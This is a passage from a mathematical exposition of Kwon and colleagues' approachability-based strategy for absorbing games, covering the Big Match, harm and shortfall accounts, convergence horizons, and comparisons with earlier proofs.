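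As averages, these are $3\varepsilon/n$ for the harm and $3/n^{1/4}$ for the shortfall. Blackwell's usual strategy gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for both. Player 1 reduces the shortfall more slowly in exchange for much tighter control of the harm. The exponent 3/4 is one of many possible choices, but it has to be above 1/2 so that the squares of the caps have a finite sum, and below 1 so that $T\mu_T$ tends to infinity.

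Kwon and colleagues see uses for time-varying inner products outside games with absorbing states. AdaGrad, an optimization method from machine learning, also rescales coordinates over time. They suggest combining it with regret matching, an algorithm based on approachability that has done well at solving large games.

### Balancing harm against shortfall

For each day, the half-space condition gives an explicit quitting probability:

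$$a_t=\mu_t\cdot\frac{\mu_tS_{t-1}}{H_{t-1}+\mu_tS_{t-1}},$$

or 0 if both totals are 0. With this choice, the inner product of $r_t$ with $(H_{t-1},S_{t-1})$ is exactly zero, whether Player 2 picks L or R.

The fraction determines how much of the permitted risk Player 1 takes. $H$ is the probability of having quit against R minus the probability of having quit against L, if that difference is positive. $S$ is roughly the surplus of L's over R's, so it measures how much Player 1 has lost by staying. $S$ gives less weight to days that Player 1 was unlikely to reach and to days on which Player 1 used much of the cap. A large $S$ moves the quitting probability toward the cap, and a large $H$ moves it back toward 0.

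The first few days with $\varepsilon=0.1$ show both effects. The totals in the table are those at the start of the day.

| Day | Cap | Harm $H$ | Shortfall $S$ | Quitting probability | Player 2's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | L |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.059 | R |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 1.00 | 0.019 | R |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.006 | L |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 1.22 | 0.010 | |

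Player 1 uses the whole cap on day 2, when there is a shortfall and no harm. The R that day creates some harm, so Player 1 uses only about 42 percent of the cap on day 3. A second R increases the harm and reduces the shortfall, which makes quitting still less likely. After the L on day 4, quitting becomes more likely again.

Blackwell and Ferguson's rule depends only on the surplus of R's or L's. Here Player 1 also needs the day number, the chance of still being in the game, and the record of harm.

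If Player 2 always picks R, there is never a shortfall, so Player 1 never quits and earns 1 every day. If Player 2 always picks L, Player 1 uses the full cap from day 2 on. The caps sum to infinity, so Player 1 is certain to quit against L eventually. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chance of having quit by day 10,000 is about 97 percent.

To get the guarantee, add up the three possible losses. The harm from earlier quits costs at most $3\varepsilon$, the shortfall at most $3/T^{1/4}$, and the omitted part at most $2/T+1/(\varepsilon T^{1/4})$. Once $T\ge\varepsilon^{-8}$, each is at most $3\varepsilon$, so

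$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g_T]\ge-9\varepsilon$$

against every strategy of Player 2. The strategy does not depend on $T$, so the guarantee is uniform.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this means a payoff of at least −0.9 after 100 million days, barely above the worst possible payoff of −1. Adding the three losses without rounding them up improves the guarantee to −0.43. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy with $N=19$ guarantees a payoff above −0.1 on this scale after 400 days, while the bound of Kwon and colleagues requires $\varepsilon=1/90$ and about $4\times10^{15}$ days to guarantee −0.1.

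### From the Big Match to every absorbing game

In a general absorbing game, Player 1 may not have one row that always continues and another that always quits. Kwon and colleagues replace the two rows with two mixed actions. The risky action $x_\lambda$ is optimal in the discounted game at some low rate $\lambda$, and the safe action $x_0$ is a limit of such optimal actions as the rate goes to 0. In the Big Match, $x_0$ is Stay, and $x_\lambda$ quits with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. On day $t$, Player 1 plays the mixture

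$$a_t x_\lambda+(1-a_t)x_0,$$

so $a_t$ is now the weight on the risky action.

Let $v_\lambda$ be the discounted value. For each column $j$, let $D(j)$ be the expected payoff today from $x_\lambda$ minus $v_\lambda$. Let $F(j)$ be the probability that $x_\lambda$ ends play against $j$, multiplied by the average amount by which the frozen payoff then exceeds $v_\lambda$. Because $x_\lambda$ secures $v_\lambda$ in the discounted game,

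$$\lambda D(j)+(1-\lambda)F(j)\ge0\quad\text{for every } j.$$

Against any column, therefore, either the current payoff is good or ending play is profitable. In the rescaled Big Match with $\lambda=0.01$, $D$ is about −0.98 against L and 0.98 against R, while $F$ is about 0.0099 against L and −0.0099 against R.

The safe action deserves its name because today's payoff drops out of the inequality as $\lambda$ goes to 0. If $x_0$ ends play, the expected frozen payoff is at least the limiting value. And since $x_\lambda$ is close to $x_0$ at low rates, the two actions earn nearly the same on a day when play continues. Up to a small error, the expected average payoff is therefore at least

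$$v_\lambda+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{s<t}c_s a_s F(j_s)+c_t D(j_t)\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is again the chance that play has not ended before day $t$.

The last term does not contain $a_t$, so Player 1 cannot steer it directly on day $t$. This is the problem that the cap created in the Big Match, and the same remedy works. Kwon and colleagues multiply $D(j_t)$ by $1-a_t/\mu_t$ and use the auxiliary payoff

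$$r_t=-c_t\Big(a_t F(j_t),\;\Big(1-\frac{a_t}{\mu_t}\Big)D(j_t)\Big).$$

Player 1 now needs one weight that satisfies the half-space condition against every column. The inequality between $D$ and $F$ ensures that such a weight exists. With $H$ and $S$ defined as before, one that works is

$$a_t=\mu_t\cdot\frac{\mu_tS_{t-1}}{\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}H_{t-1}+\mu_tS_{t-1}}.$$

The half-space condition sets a minimum weight on the risky action when $D(j)$ is negative and a maximum weight when $F(j)$ is negative. The inequality keeps these bounds from conflicting, since this $a_t$ always lies between them. Kwon and colleagues calculate the weight from the columns with negative $D$, but their proof works for any weight up to $\mu_t$ that satisfies the half-space condition.

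Their theorem again uses $\mu_t=\varepsilon t^{-3/4}$. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and with $\lambda$ low enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$, Player 1 falls at most $8\varepsilon$ short of the value whenever

$$T\ge256\,\lambda^{-4}\varepsilon^{-12}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the horizon is $2.56\times10^{22}$ days, about five billion times the age of the universe. Even then, the permitted loss is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the horizon by 4,096, even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

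The discount rate matters because the risky action may rarely end play. Against a column with negative $D(j)$, the inequality only ensures that $x_\lambda$ ends play with a probability of order $\lambda$. Player 1 also gives $x_\lambda$ a weight of at most $\mu_t$, so play can last about $1/(\lambda\mu_t)$ days.

Much of this slowness comes from the strategy itself, not just from the estimates in the proof. If Player 2 always picks L in the Big Match, the general strategy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$ takes almost a billion days to reach a 50% chance of having quit.

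The cap can also slow Player 1 down unnecessarily. In the game from Renault's tutorial, where Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 forever if one player quits alone, the optimal stationary strategy at $\lambda=0.01$ quits with probability 1/11 each day. If Player 2 never quits, Player 1 has an even chance of having quit after about a week under this strategy. The capped strategy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes more than 160,000 days to reach the same chance, even though the harm account stays at 0 throughout. The construction is therefore much more useful for explaining how Player 1 can balance the two aims than as a practical way to play.

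### How the proof differs from earlier ones

Kohlberg does not derive his quitting probabilities from optimal play in discounted games. Mertens and colleagues use discounted-optimal actions, but at infinitely many possible discount rates. Kwon and colleagues need only two actions, one that is optimal at a single positive rate and the limit of the optimal actions as the rate goes to 0, and they vary the weights on these actions instead of the rate.

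Their proof also does not assume that the discounted values converge as $\lambda$ falls. Player 1 can choose a discount rate at which the discounted value is near its highest limiting level and guarantee almost that much in every long game. Player 2 can likewise choose a rate at which the value is near its lowest limiting level and hold Player 1 to little more than that. Since Player 1 cannot guarantee more than Player 2 allows, the two levels must be equal. Mertens and colleagues instead rely on the theory behind Mertens and Neyman's strategy and on an earlier characterization of the limit value.

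The most similar strategy is the one by Hansen and colleagues, which uses a clock and three memory states. It also mixes a careful action with a risky one that is optimal at a low discount rate. In their strategy, the weights are the probabilities of the memory states, which change according to fairly complicated rules, and Player 1 divides time into blocks of increasing length. Kwon and colleagues derive the weights from the two accounts and need no blocks. Their proof is shorter, but Player 1 must store running totals that can take many more than three values.

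### Which guarantees carry over

The theorem concerns the expected payoff. No choice of caps or inner products extends it to the realized average in the Big Match, because no strategy keeps that average near or above the value with probability near one.

The average must also start from the first day. Neyman shows that some other problems don't need this restriction. If one decision-maker faces finitely many states and actions, a stationary strategy that is optimal at all low discount rates is also optimal under every way of weighing the days that does not change when the days shift by one. The same holds in two-player games where both players have optimal stationary strategies, such as games with perfect information. In the Big Match, Player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy.

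The method also does not handle arbitrary targets. The auxiliary vector has two coordinates, but its target only keeps a scalar payoff from falling too low. Suppose Player 1 wanted the average payoff in the rescaled Big Match to approach 0 from both sides. The natural auxiliary target would be the origin instead of the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. If Player 2 plays R with certainty, the first coordinate is 0 only if $a_t=0$ and the second only if $a_t=\mu_t$, so Blackwell's condition fails. A different auxiliary problem would not help, because no strategy approaches this two-sided target uniformly.

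Kwon and colleagues hope to extend their method in another direction, to near-optimal play in stochastic games with more than one non-absorbing state.
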